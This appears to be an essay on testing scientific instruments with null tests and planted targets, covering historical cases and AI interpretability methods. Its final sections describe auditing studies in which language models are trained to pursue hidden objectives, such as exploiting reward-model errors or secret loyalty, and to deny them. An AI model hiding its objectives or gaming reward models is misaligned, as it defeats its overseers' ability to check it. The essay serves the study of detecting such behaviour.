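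A label can be interpreted loosely enough to cover one more example, and "pointed things" is already fairly broad. The dobermann and the snail are therefore better evidence than the fox, because they show that the label also excludes something. Kepler's precaution would help here too. Two people could label the same neuron from different sets of examples without conferring, then each try to predict its response to the other's set.

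Nanda also worries that a correct label may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with other neurons, and no amount of agreement about pointed objects would reveal it.

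## Third test: point the instrument where there is nothing to find

A null test runs an instrument on something known to lack a feature, to see whether the feature shows up anyway. If the professors in Bologna suspected that Galileo's telescope put spots beside bright objects, they could have pointed it at distant lanterns, which have no moons, and counted how often spots appeared. The share of such blank targets on which the feature appears is a direct estimate of the instrument's false-positive rate. The professors could have made this estimate without knowing anything about Jupiter.

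The reliability of the estimate depends on the number and choice of blanks. An instrument with a false-positive rate of almost 10% would produce no false reports on 30 lanterns about 5% of the time, so passing that test doesn't rule out a fairly bad instrument. The blanks must also share whatever features of the real target cause false reports. A dim lantern, for example, might not cause the stray reflections that a bright planet does.

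### A missing prism

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made weak sparks and phosphorescent paint look slightly brighter. Many other physicists looked for the effect and failed to see it, but this was inconclusive, like the early failures to see Jupiter's moons. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited in 1904 and saw no change in a spark, his hosts said his eyes were not sensitive enough.

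Wood then tested the people who said they could see it. In his letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N ray* reproduces, he says he asked them to watch a screen and announce when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

Wood's best-known test involved an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Observers located the spectrum by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it in a dark room. Wood quietly removed the prism. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, Blondlot went on seeing the same pattern. Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant whether the prism's edge pointed left or right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, but someone who could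 tell 90% of the time would do so only once in 1,000. Finally, Wood secretly swapped a steel file, whose rays supposedly made a dim clock face easier to see, for a piece of wood of the same size and shape. His colleague saw the clock's hands just as well.

The observers therefore reported the effect about as readily without the prism or the file as with them, so the likelihood ratio of their reports was close to 1. This removes most of the reason for believing in the radiation, though it does not prove that no such radiation exists.

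The remaining evidence was a set of photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without. Wood noted that the spark's brightness varied by about 25% anyway, and that the experimenter built up the two images by moving the plate by hand every five seconds. Someone who knew which image should be brighter could unconsciously favour it, and an extra quarter of a second each time would add 5% to the exposure. Wood proposed a fair test with two sealed, identical-looking screens, one containing wet paper and the other dry, only one of which should let the rays through. One person would change the screens and keep a record, while another took a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. If a coin toss decided the screen each time, the chance of matching twelve photographs to the right screens by luck would be 1 in 4,096.

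### Canals on a classroom wall

In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli saw a network of fine straight lines on Mars, and other observers later drew similar ones. Some people thought Martians had built these "canals". Nobody could test what observers would draw if Mars had no canals, so Evans and Maunder made paper discs to represent the planet. *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars* (1903) describes how they hung the discs, which were a few inches wide, in front of classes of boys from a Greenwich school, who sat 15 to 62 feet away. The boys, mostly aged twelve to fourteen, knew nothing about Mars. They were told to draw everything they could see and be sure of, and nobody mentioned lines.

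What they drew depended heavily on what else was on the disc:

| On the disc | Boys | Boys who drew canals |
|---|---|---|
| Large dark regions, no small marks | 19 | 0 |
| The same kind of regions plus six black dots | 20 | 5 |
| Dots copied from Percival Lowell's map, plus three short, faint canals | 20 | 20 (all added canals that were not there) |
| Lowell's canals without the dots | 11 | 10 |

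The boys joined the dots with straight lines, even when the dots were too small for them to see separately. Other discs had small wavy lines and irregular marks, and the boys drew these as canals too. On one such disc, boys in the nearest seats could begin to make out the real marks. Those sitting a little over 25 feet away drew the most canals, five each on average, while those more than 37 feet away drew about 1.3.

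The drawings also confirm that agreement between observers can be weak evidence when they share a source of error. The boys worked separately, yet they agreed better about the canals than about the broad features actually on the disc. Three of them put the same short canal in the same place. The best draughtsmen generally drew the most canals, so trusting only the most skilful observers would have made the error worse.

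If Evans and Maunder had used only the disc without small marks, they would have measured a false-positive rate of zero and might have concluded that the canals were real. The rate was high only for blanks with the right kind of fine detail, and Evans and Maunder could not know whether Mars had such detail. Their experiment showed that drawings of canals were poor evidence for canals, since boys drew canals at least as readily from dots as from lines.

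Evans and Maunder went further and declared the canals non-existent, relying on the disc that had canals actually drawn on it, a small example of a planted target. Ten of eleven boys drew those canals without hesitation, at every distance tried. A long line remains visible when it is much thinner than the smallest dot a person can see, so if Mars had lines like those on the maps, every observer should have seen them and there would have been no controversy. This is a good argument, although a still disc in a bright classroom is easier to see than a planet viewed through a telescope and the Earth's unsteady air.

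### A salmon in a brain scanner

A functional brain scanner divides the head into thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and software tests each one for a change in signal while the subject does a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used this procedure on a dead salmon, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to decide what the people were feeling.

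The software counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a large change less than once in 1,000 times, and ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. That threshold should give about eight false positives, and the chance of at least one would be 99.97% if the voxels were independent. Sixteen is twice the expected number, but neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the software blurs the image, so false positives occur in clusters.

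Researchers can correct for making so many comparisons. One type of correction limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan. The simplest version divides the acceptable chance, say 5%, by the number of tests, so each of the 8,064 voxels has to pass a threshold of about one in 160,000. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels are related, so Bennett and colleagues used a method that allows for the blurring. They also tried a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. With either method, no voxels in the salmon registered as active, even when they raised the acceptable level from 5% to 25%.

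The statistical corrections were well known, and every major software package included them, but many researchers didn't use them. For the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted studies that five journals had published in 2008. Their figures add up to 143 of 490 studies that reported results without correction. At one conference session, 33 of 42 posters did the same. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

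Correcting for multiple comparisons guards only against chance findings. It does not help if researchers pick the voxels that best fit their hypothesis and then use the same data to report how well those voxels fit. It also lowers the detection rate, because the stricter threshold excludes some weak but real signals.

### Explanations of a network that knows nothing

Null tests are easy to run on neural networks, because anyone with the files can replace the weights, the numbers set by training, with random ones. The resulting network has the same structure but has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test programs that draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer, such as a bird's head and wings. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from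 the output, and redrew the maps. If a map explains how the network recognises a bird, it should change substantially once the network can no longer recognise one.

Some methods passed this test. Maps based on gradients (how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly) and maps from a method called GradCAM both changed substantially. But maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any network. People had found such maps convincing because a bird detector could plausibly use a bird's outline.

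Two more methods were harder to judge by eye. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the network does, and the digit's shape remains visible. People could still make out the subject of the picture in these maps when the network was randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps numerically with those from the trained network, including whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

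They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a digit as relevant. If an explanation of a diagnosis from a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

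Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words in a text the feature responded to. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a control where a word got new random numbers each time it appeared, so the procedure did not give everything a high score.

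That control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network gives the word "serendipitous" the same starting numbers every time and passes them through the same random layers, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and the description "responds to 'serendipitous'" will be correct. Retraining the autoencoder to see whether the feature recurs would not expose the problem, since the words are the same in every run. As with the sparkles on an ultrasound screen, whether the feature is an artifact depends on the claim. The feature is a real pattern in the activations, and it is an artifact only if it is presented as something the network has learned.

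Heap and colleagues did find one difference. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features from the trained network responded to a wider range of words in later layers. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something a trained model has learned, but they do not claim that autoencoders fail to do so.

Another null test randomises the tool instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of editing single facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This is somewhat weaker evidence against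 autoencoders than it seems, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. That lets a direction move up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. So training the directions does help, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

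Methods that intervene in a network's computation can also produce spurious explanations of random networks. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that supposedly produces some behaviour, and researchers test it by switching off everything else. In causal abstraction, they propose a simple algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and check that changing those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites exhaustive searches that found both kinds of explanation in small random networks, and a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks in general.

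### How good is good enough?

If random networks often score fairly well, researchers need to know how much better the trained one has to be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a standard statistical test. Run the whole method on the trained network and on *B* null networks, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the observed one) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a probe on the trained network classifies 85% of sentences correctly, and probes on 4 of 99 random networks do at least as well. Then *p* = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top five 5% of the time. The 1 in each sum counts the trained network itself, so *p* can never be zero, even with only a few random networks. With 20, the lowest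 possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A *p* of 0.05 works more like a false-positive rate than a 95% chance that the finding is right. If 80% of real findings would produce a *p* this low, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 64%.

The null networks have to go through every step the trained network did, including any search. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that programs for finding circuits often scan many candidates and refine them along the way. A researcher who reports the best of 500 circuits in the trained network should compare it with the best of 500 in each random network, not with a typical circuit.

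*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- **Whether a film review is positive.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT, although the later layers were moving in that direction.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
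- **The location of places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's embeddings, the numbers it assigns to words before any other processing, already explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through randomised layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones.

The film reviews show why guessing is the wrong comparison. Random layers preserve the difference between "terrible" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn sentiment from the words without using anything BERT has learned. But BERT's failure to beat the random networks doesn't show that it has learned nothing about sentiment, because the probes saw only 1,000 sentences, and a larger sample or a harder task might reveal a difference. Similarly, the results for parts of speech don't mean that the other layers lack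 the information, since the words themselves carry much of it.

### Choosing what to randomise

The test for locations kept the embeddings and randomised only the later layers, because the question was what those layers add. Other questions need other nulls:

| Null | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The network's structure, the text and the tool were enough to produce the result |
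| Keep the embeddings, randomise the rest | The information was already in the embeddings |
| Randomise one block of layers | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Use a partly trained copy | The result was already present at that earlier stage of training |
| Shuffle the labels | The probe would do as well with labels that have nothing to do with the text |
| Rotate the activations at random | The result does not depend on which neuron carries which number |

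An unsuitable null can be far too easy to beat. A probe for positive reviews on a version of BERT with random weights would do better than the same probe with shuffled labels, because the words in a review are related to its label. Someone who used only shuffled labels would therefore accept a result that a comparison with random weights would cast doubt on.

Some nulls are impossible to beat. Rotating the activations changes every number but keeps the angles and distances between activation vectors, so a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can recover exactly the same information afterwards. The comparison therefore can't support the probe's result, though a claim about a single neuron might fail it.

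A partly trained copy of a model is useful for testing claims about how the model does something it learned late in training. If a supposed circuit for addition scores just as well in a copy that cannot yet add, the circuit probably isn't what makes addition work. A copy with random weights might not reveal this, because it lacks the knowledge of language that a partly trained copy already has.

### Decoys for features

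A sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features has the salmon's problem on a larger scale. If none of the features had anything to do with whether a review is positive, testing each at the 5% level would give about 1,600 false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by giving each feature a decoy, called a knockoff. Each decoy is a set of artificial values that correlates with the other features and their decoys just as the real feature does, but adds no information about the reviews beyond what the real features contain.

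A classifier then uses the features and the decoys together to predict whether each review is positive. Each feature gets a score, which is the size of its own weight in the classifier minus the size of its decoy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the useless features should be spread evenly on both sides of zero. The number of features with scores below −0.2, for example, is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above 0.2. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method looks for the lowest threshold *t* at which

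(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar tried this on 4,096 film reviews and the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula therefore implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

The 10% is an average over many repetitions, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these particular 129 are false. The figure also depends on how realistic the decoys are. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, but autoencoder features are often exactly zero. For example, one of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only about 5% of the reviews. The method also assumes that useless features will produce negative scores by chance, yet Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading.

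The bigger difficulty is that a feature can fail without being noise. The method tests whether a feature adds information to the other 511. If two features are exact copies and both track positive reviews perfectly, neither adds anything to the other, so both fail. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but some of them may instead carry information that other features also carry.

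### When several explanations fit

Redundancy causes more trouble for explanations of how a network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar", because a wrong finding can easily clear it. Its main example is a network small enough to check by hand. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the network always outputs its input.

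Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two parts of a network, A or B, produces its output. With B switched off, the output is still always right, which suggests that A is the circuit. Switching off A instead suggests just as strongly that the circuit is B. Both explanations fit perfectly, although the first leaves no role for B and the second leaves none for A. If no circuit in any of 99 random networks fits as well, both explanations get the best possible *p*, 0.01. Comparison with random networks can show that the fit is not an accident, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well.

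Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Astronomers faced it when Copernicus's and Tycho's systems predicted the same phases of Venus, and testing the telescope on lanterns could not have shown which system was right. In the small network, neither preferring the simplest explanation nor collecting more inputs helps, because A and B are equally simple and both are correct for every input.

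A different intervention does help. Instead of switching parts off, the researcher can force one of them to be 1 while the input is 0:

| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The real network | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if the circuit is A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if the circuit is B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if the circuit is A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both parts predicts both results.

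The problem also arises outside contrived examples. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible explanation. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that in larger models, rewording the prompts that define a behaviour can lead to a substantially different circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found from different random starts. The circuit that scored higher on the usual measure of how faithfully it reproduces the network sometimes performed worse on new prompts.

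Either A or B will do if the explanation is only used to predict the network's normal output, but someone who tries to disable the behaviour by removing A will fail because B takes over. Researchers have seen this kind of compensation in real language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence allows until further interventions rule some of them out. For the small network, the report would be "either part is enough". In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions are needed, because the backup parts may become active only in certain contexts.

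## Fourth test: make a target whose true state is known

In 1660 astronomers had two rival explanations for the strange appearance of Saturn, and nobody could go there to see which was right. The Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in Florence whose patron was Prince Leopoldo de' Medici, built a small model of Saturn and looked at it through telescopes. The model was a planted target, an object or signal that investigators make themselves so that they know its true state. A planted target can show whether an instrument reports something that is there and gets its shape right, whereas a blank target shows only how often the instrument reports something that isn't there.

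### Saturn at the end of a gallery

Through early telescopes, Saturn looked like three separate bodies in some years, a disc with two handles in others, and occasionally a plain disc. In 1659 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens proposed that a flat ring surrounds the planet and that we see it at different tilts. He blamed the reports of three bodies on inferior telescopes. This offended Eustachio Divini, a telescope maker in Rome, who in 1660 published a reply written with the Jesuit Honoré Fabri. According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, they proposed instead that Saturn has four moons that move about behind it, with two dark ones alternately hiding and revealing two bright ones. They asked Leopoldo to decide who was right.

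Astronomers could have waited until the ring was nearly edge-on again and looked with better telescopes, but that would have taken eight or nine years. Giannini, in *An indirect convergence between the Accademia del Cimento and the Montmor Academy*, gives this delay as one reason the academy built a model instead.

*The Study of Saturn's Rings, 1610-1675* (Van Helden, 1970) describes the experiment. The academicians gave the model's ring the proportions in Huygens's book and put the model at the end of a gallery, about 72 metres from the observers. Four torches, hidden from the observers, lit it. With the ring almost edge-on, the better of two telescopes, nearly 7 metres long, showed an unbroken streak of light on each side of the globe. The worse one showed a globe with a small separate globe on either side, as in the old drawings of Saturn.

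Geometry explains the difference. Huygens made the ring 9/4 as wide as the planet. Suppose the gap between them is as wide as the band of the ring. On each side of the planet, a tilted ring then appears as two thin strips, one passing in front and one behind, that merge farther out into a single patch of light. At its tallest, the patch is about four times as tall as either strip is next to the planet, however slight the tilt. Through a weak telescope, the strips are invisible and the patches blur into round spots.

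The academicians realised that they were poor judges of their own model because they knew it had a ring and could trace faint connections that a stranger might miss. They brought in people who had not seen the model up close, some of them uneducated, and had each one draw it alone, with the naked eye, from about 21 metres away. Almost all drew a disc between two little balls. One man with excellent eyesight drew a band around the globe, and a few drew shapes that resembled nothing in the model.

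Before this test, drawings of three bodies seemed to be evidence against the ring. Suppose an astronomer thought that a poor telescope would show three bodies 80% of the time if Saturn had Fabri's moons, but only 5% of the time if it had a ring. Each independent drawing of three bodies would then multiply the odds in Fabri's favour by 16. Once the astronomer learned that nearly everyone who looked at a ring under poor conditions drew three bodies, the drawings would barely change the odds. With the model, astronomers could explain fifty years of disagreement among competent observers without supposing that some had been careless.

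The academy tested Fabri's theory in the same way, with a model of the planet and four moons. The model reproduced the three bodies and the plain disc, but never the continuous handles, although the academicians tried many arrangements. Fabri responded in 1661 by adding two more bright moons. He also said he had built models of both theories and that both could account for everything people had seen. A model can show that one arrangement could produce a reading, but it can't rule out every other arrangement, including versions of Fabri's theory with more moons.

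The experiment supported Huygens's theory and also improved it. Huygens believed that the ring was thick and that it disappeared when edge-on because its outer edge reflected no light. The academicians could make their ring disappear only by making it very thin and smooth. Even bumps no higher in proportion than the Earth's highest mountains showed up as a bright line. Giovanni Alfonso Borelli, who wrote the main reports, correctly concluded that Saturn's ring was probably very thin, though Huygens disagreed.

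People still had to observe Saturn itself to find out whether it had a ring. In the summer of 1660, most of the academicians saw a dark streak on the ring where the planet's shadow should fall. Four moons could not easily explain this streak. A few years later, the telescope maker Giuseppe Campani drew the ring passing in front of the planet on one side and behind it on the other. Fabri called the ring probable in 1665 and fully accepted it in 1667. Van Helden considers the dispute over by 1670.

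### A grid that everyone can read

Microscopists can buy a planted target by the tube. The tiny lettered grids that helped to locate the dense bodies in blood platelets start as large pen-and-ink drawings. A manufacturer shrinks each drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Through a microscope, the user sees the same squares and letters that someone drew at full size.

In *Microscopes*, Hacking argues that he knows this image is correct because people made the grid that way. About a dozen kinds of microscope, which rely on unrelated physical processes, show the same letters. He thinks someone who still doubted the grid would have to believe in a demon that tampers with microscopes.

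Van Fraassen objected that the argument is circular. As Kusch explains the objection in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (2015), the grid can validate the microscope only if the shrinking preserved the pattern, and part of the evidence that it did comes from looking at shrunken grids through microscopes. Hacking himself says this. Kusch thinks the objection succeeds but observes that it has not persuaded most readers. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (2022) describes van Fraassen's reply as formally correct but unsatisfying.

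Perhaps the circularity objection is unsatisfying because the circularity could hide an error only through an unlikely coincidence. Suppose the shrinking process had turned the letter P into a smudge. For the error to go unnoticed, the microscope would have to turn that smudge back into a P, the next smudge into a Q, and so on across the disc. Two processes with unrelated faults are very unlikely to cancel each other out like this, let alone for a dozen microscopes. The user can also check the shrinking without a microscope, by looking at Magnus's series of ever smaller grids until the letters become too small to see. Beyond that point, they have to assume that the process continues to work as before, but this assumption is about photography and not about microscopes.

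A more practical limitation is that the grid is made of metal. It has sharp edges and high contrast and keeps its shape when a technician prepares it for viewing, whereas a living cell is soft, wet and mostly transparent. A microscope that reproduces every letter on the grid accurately could still show a mesosome in a bacterium, because the chemical that produces mesosomes does not affect metal. The grid tests only the optics, so biologists have to test the preparation on something it could damage.

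### The Big Dog

In the most elaborate test of this kind, a planted target fooled several hundred scientists, who had agreed to the test in advance. LIGO, a pair of observatories in Washington State and Louisiana, looks for gravitational waves, which are slight distortions of space that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. Its first detectors could sense movements about one ten-thousandth the width of a proton. In 2010 nobody had yet directly detected a gravitational wave. The physicist Joseph Weber had earlier claimed detections, but other groups had failed to confirm them.

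A few members of the collaboration had permission to secretly move the detectors' mirrors in a way that imitated a gravitational wave. They could do this once, several times or never, and they sealed the details in an envelope. According to LIGO's account, a strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010, clearly in both LIGO detectors and more weakly in Virgo, a detector in Italy. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The collaboration asked other observatories to photograph that part of the sky and spent months looking for a fault that could have produced the signal.

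The analysts also had to estimate how often noise alone would look like this. They shifted one detector's record in time against another's and counted the matches. A real wave reaches both LIGO sites within about a hundredth of a second, so matches that appear only after a shift of several seconds are almost certainly accidents. From this null test, the analysts estimated that noise would produce such a convincing event about once in 7,000 years. They had searched about 204 days of data from that run, so the chance that noise would produce one during the whole search was roughly 1 in 12,500.

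The collaboration wrote a paper announcing evidence for a direct detection and voted unanimously that the case was good enough. On 14 March 2011, someone opened the envelope in front of 300 people and revealed that the Big Dog was a fake signal. The published paper, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), reports no gravitational waves once the fake was removed.

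The analysts had correctly concluded that the signal was neither noise nor an accidental fault. But they thought it came from two black holes in Canis Major, while the envelope specified a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. The discrepancy arose because the people who made the fake signal had used an outdated description of the wave and reversed a sign in one detector. When the analysts allowed for these two errors, they recovered the intended values. So even the makers of a planted target may not know its true state, and when the instrument's result disagrees with the recorded answer, the recorded answer may be wrong.

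A single planted signal gives little information about the detection rate, since a search that misses half of such signals would still pass the test half the time. To estimate that rate, LIGO uses many simulated signals that the analysts know about. The secret signal tested the steps that depend on human judgement, such as deciding which explanations to rule out and when to stop looking. A LIGO presentation (2017) points out that the possibility of a fake gave scientists a reason to think again, whether they were inclined to believe in the event or to dismiss it. One participant recalled in Nautilus that the team had never worked so hard and swung daily between exhilaration and exhaustion.

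An earlier exercise went less smoothly. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one planted signal fell in a period when the ground was shaking at the Louisiana site, and a quality check had excluded that period from the main list of events. The signal stood out in the excluded data, but the organisers revealed the answer before anyone had looked there, so the team never learned how it would have handled the event without knowing the answer. It did learn that its quality checks could remove a signal it was looking for.

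A planted signal can also be mistaken for a real one years later if nobody recorded it. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) searched LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 again with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007, when only the Louisiana detector was running. Their software estimated that noise would produce such a convincing signal about once in 1.2 billion years. They had already removed all the planted signals on the public list and checked internal records for others. They then examined the channel that controls one of the mirrors and found that someone had planted this signal without recording it.

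The estimate of 1.2 billion years may have been correct, but it covered only how often noise would imitate a merger. It did not account for colleagues planting fake signals. If there was even one chance in 10,000 that the records had missed a planted signal as strong as this, an unrecorded fake was a much more likely explanation than noise.

### A ring that might come from the software

The 2019 picture of the black hole M87* raised the opposite worry from Saturn. Nobody doubted that a ring could produce the data, but the software might also have produced a ring from something else. Each pair of telescopes in the Event Horizon Telescope measures how strongly one pattern of light and dark stripes is present in the image. With telescopes at only a few places on Earth, most patterns go unmeasured, so many different images fit the data. The software chooses among them using assumptions about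 what images tend to look like.

The four teams that made the first images without seeing each other's work all found a ring, but they might have shared a bias. In a second stage, the astronomers designed four artificial sources and simulated the data the same telescopes would have recorded from them. Two were a ring and a crescent. The other two, a filled disc and a pair of separate blobs, had no hole in the middle. The astronomers tried tens of thousands of combinations of software settings on the simulated data, then made images of M87* with the combinations that reproduced the sources well. Those images again showed a ring, about 40 microarcseconds across.

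The disc and the blobs were essential because software that turned everything into a ring would have passed every test if all the test sources had been rings. A ring in the picture of M87* would then have been no evidence of a ring in the sky.

In 2022 the astronomers Makoto Miyoshi, Yoshiaki Kato and Junichiro Makino published a different image from the same data, with a jet and a core with three bright features, but no ring. They argued that the telescopes barely measured patterns about 40 microarcseconds wide, and that the collaboration had made this problem worse by assuming that all the light came from a very small area. To support this, they showed that artificial data from their own planted target, a single point of light, could also produce a ring.

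This was a sensible test, because the collaboration's four main sources did not include a point. But software can usually produce a false image with bad enough settings. A false ring reconstructed from a point would be most damaging if the same settings also reproduced the disc and the blobs correctly, because the collaboration trusted those settings.

The collaboration replied that the critics had misunderstood its data and methods, and that other independent groups had found the ring in the same data. It later published an image from 2018 observations, when a telescope in Greenland had joined the array. The ring was the same size, although its brightest part had moved. The new telescope changed which patterns the array measured, so an artifact caused by the gaps in the 2017 measurements would not necessarily have stayed the same size. The case for the ring is therefore fairly strong, but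 much of the added strength comes from the new observations and the independent analyses, not from the original test sources.

### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can build a neural network whose workings they know in advance, which astronomers cannot do with a black hole. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a program that converts a short set of instructions into the weights of a working transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The instructions could, for example, sort a list or check that every opening bracket has a closing one. Tracr places each step in a known part of the network, so a researcher can run a circuit-finding tool on the network and compare the result with the real circuit.

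A target whose true state is known gives both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which are normally missing. Suppose a network has 200 connections, of which 10 belong to a planted circuit. A tool reports 12 connections, and 8 of them are right. Its detection rate is 8/10, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 4/190, or about 2.1%. Even with a high likelihood ratio of about 38, a third of the connections the tool reports are wrong, because only one in 20 of the network's connections belongs to the circuit.

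Tracr's networks are unusually tidy, however. Nobody trains them, most of their weights are zero, and each quantity has its own place. A trained network tends to mix quantities together, so a tool could do well on Tracr's networks because there is nothing to untangle. InterpBench, a collection that Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by training ordinary networks to follow known circuits. The researchers train each network so that changing the part that corresponds to a step in the circuit affects the output as changing that step should, while changing parts that correspond to no step has no effect.

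The resulting weights look much more like those of a naturally trained network, but a person still designed the circuit. It has a modest number of steps, and a person can describe what each one does. If language models solve some problems with thousands of small, overlapping rules of thumb, a tool could score perfectly on InterpBench and still give a misleadingly simple account of how those models work.

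### A model with a secret

The teams in an Anthropic experiment had a harder task, because they didn't know what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on the documents and then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

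Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This shows that the objective could be found, but not which tool was responsible. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result can't separate their effects. Four teams is also a very small sample. And planting the objective left documents in the training data that spelled out the errors the model was exploiting. An objective that a model picked up by accident would probably not come with a written description.

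A larger collection called AuditBench, released in 2026, makes it easier to compare tools. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its hidden behaviour. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigates each model with a given set of tools, and each tool is judged by how often the agent succeeds with it.

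The agent did best with tools that used another language model to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced useful clues when tested alone but did little to raise the agent's success rate, apparently because the agent didn't recognise the clues or follow them up.

The agent's success also depended a good deal on how the behaviour had been planted. It found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from documents than from example conversations, and less easily when the models had been trained more strongly against confessing. The 14 behaviours were the same in each case, so a success rate from AuditBench partly measures how the behaviours were planted.

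### From planted cases to natural ones

Success on a planted target shows that a tool can find that kind of thing under those conditions, but not that natural cases are of that kind. This matters most when the tool finds nothing, because it may have missed natural cases that differ from the planted ones.

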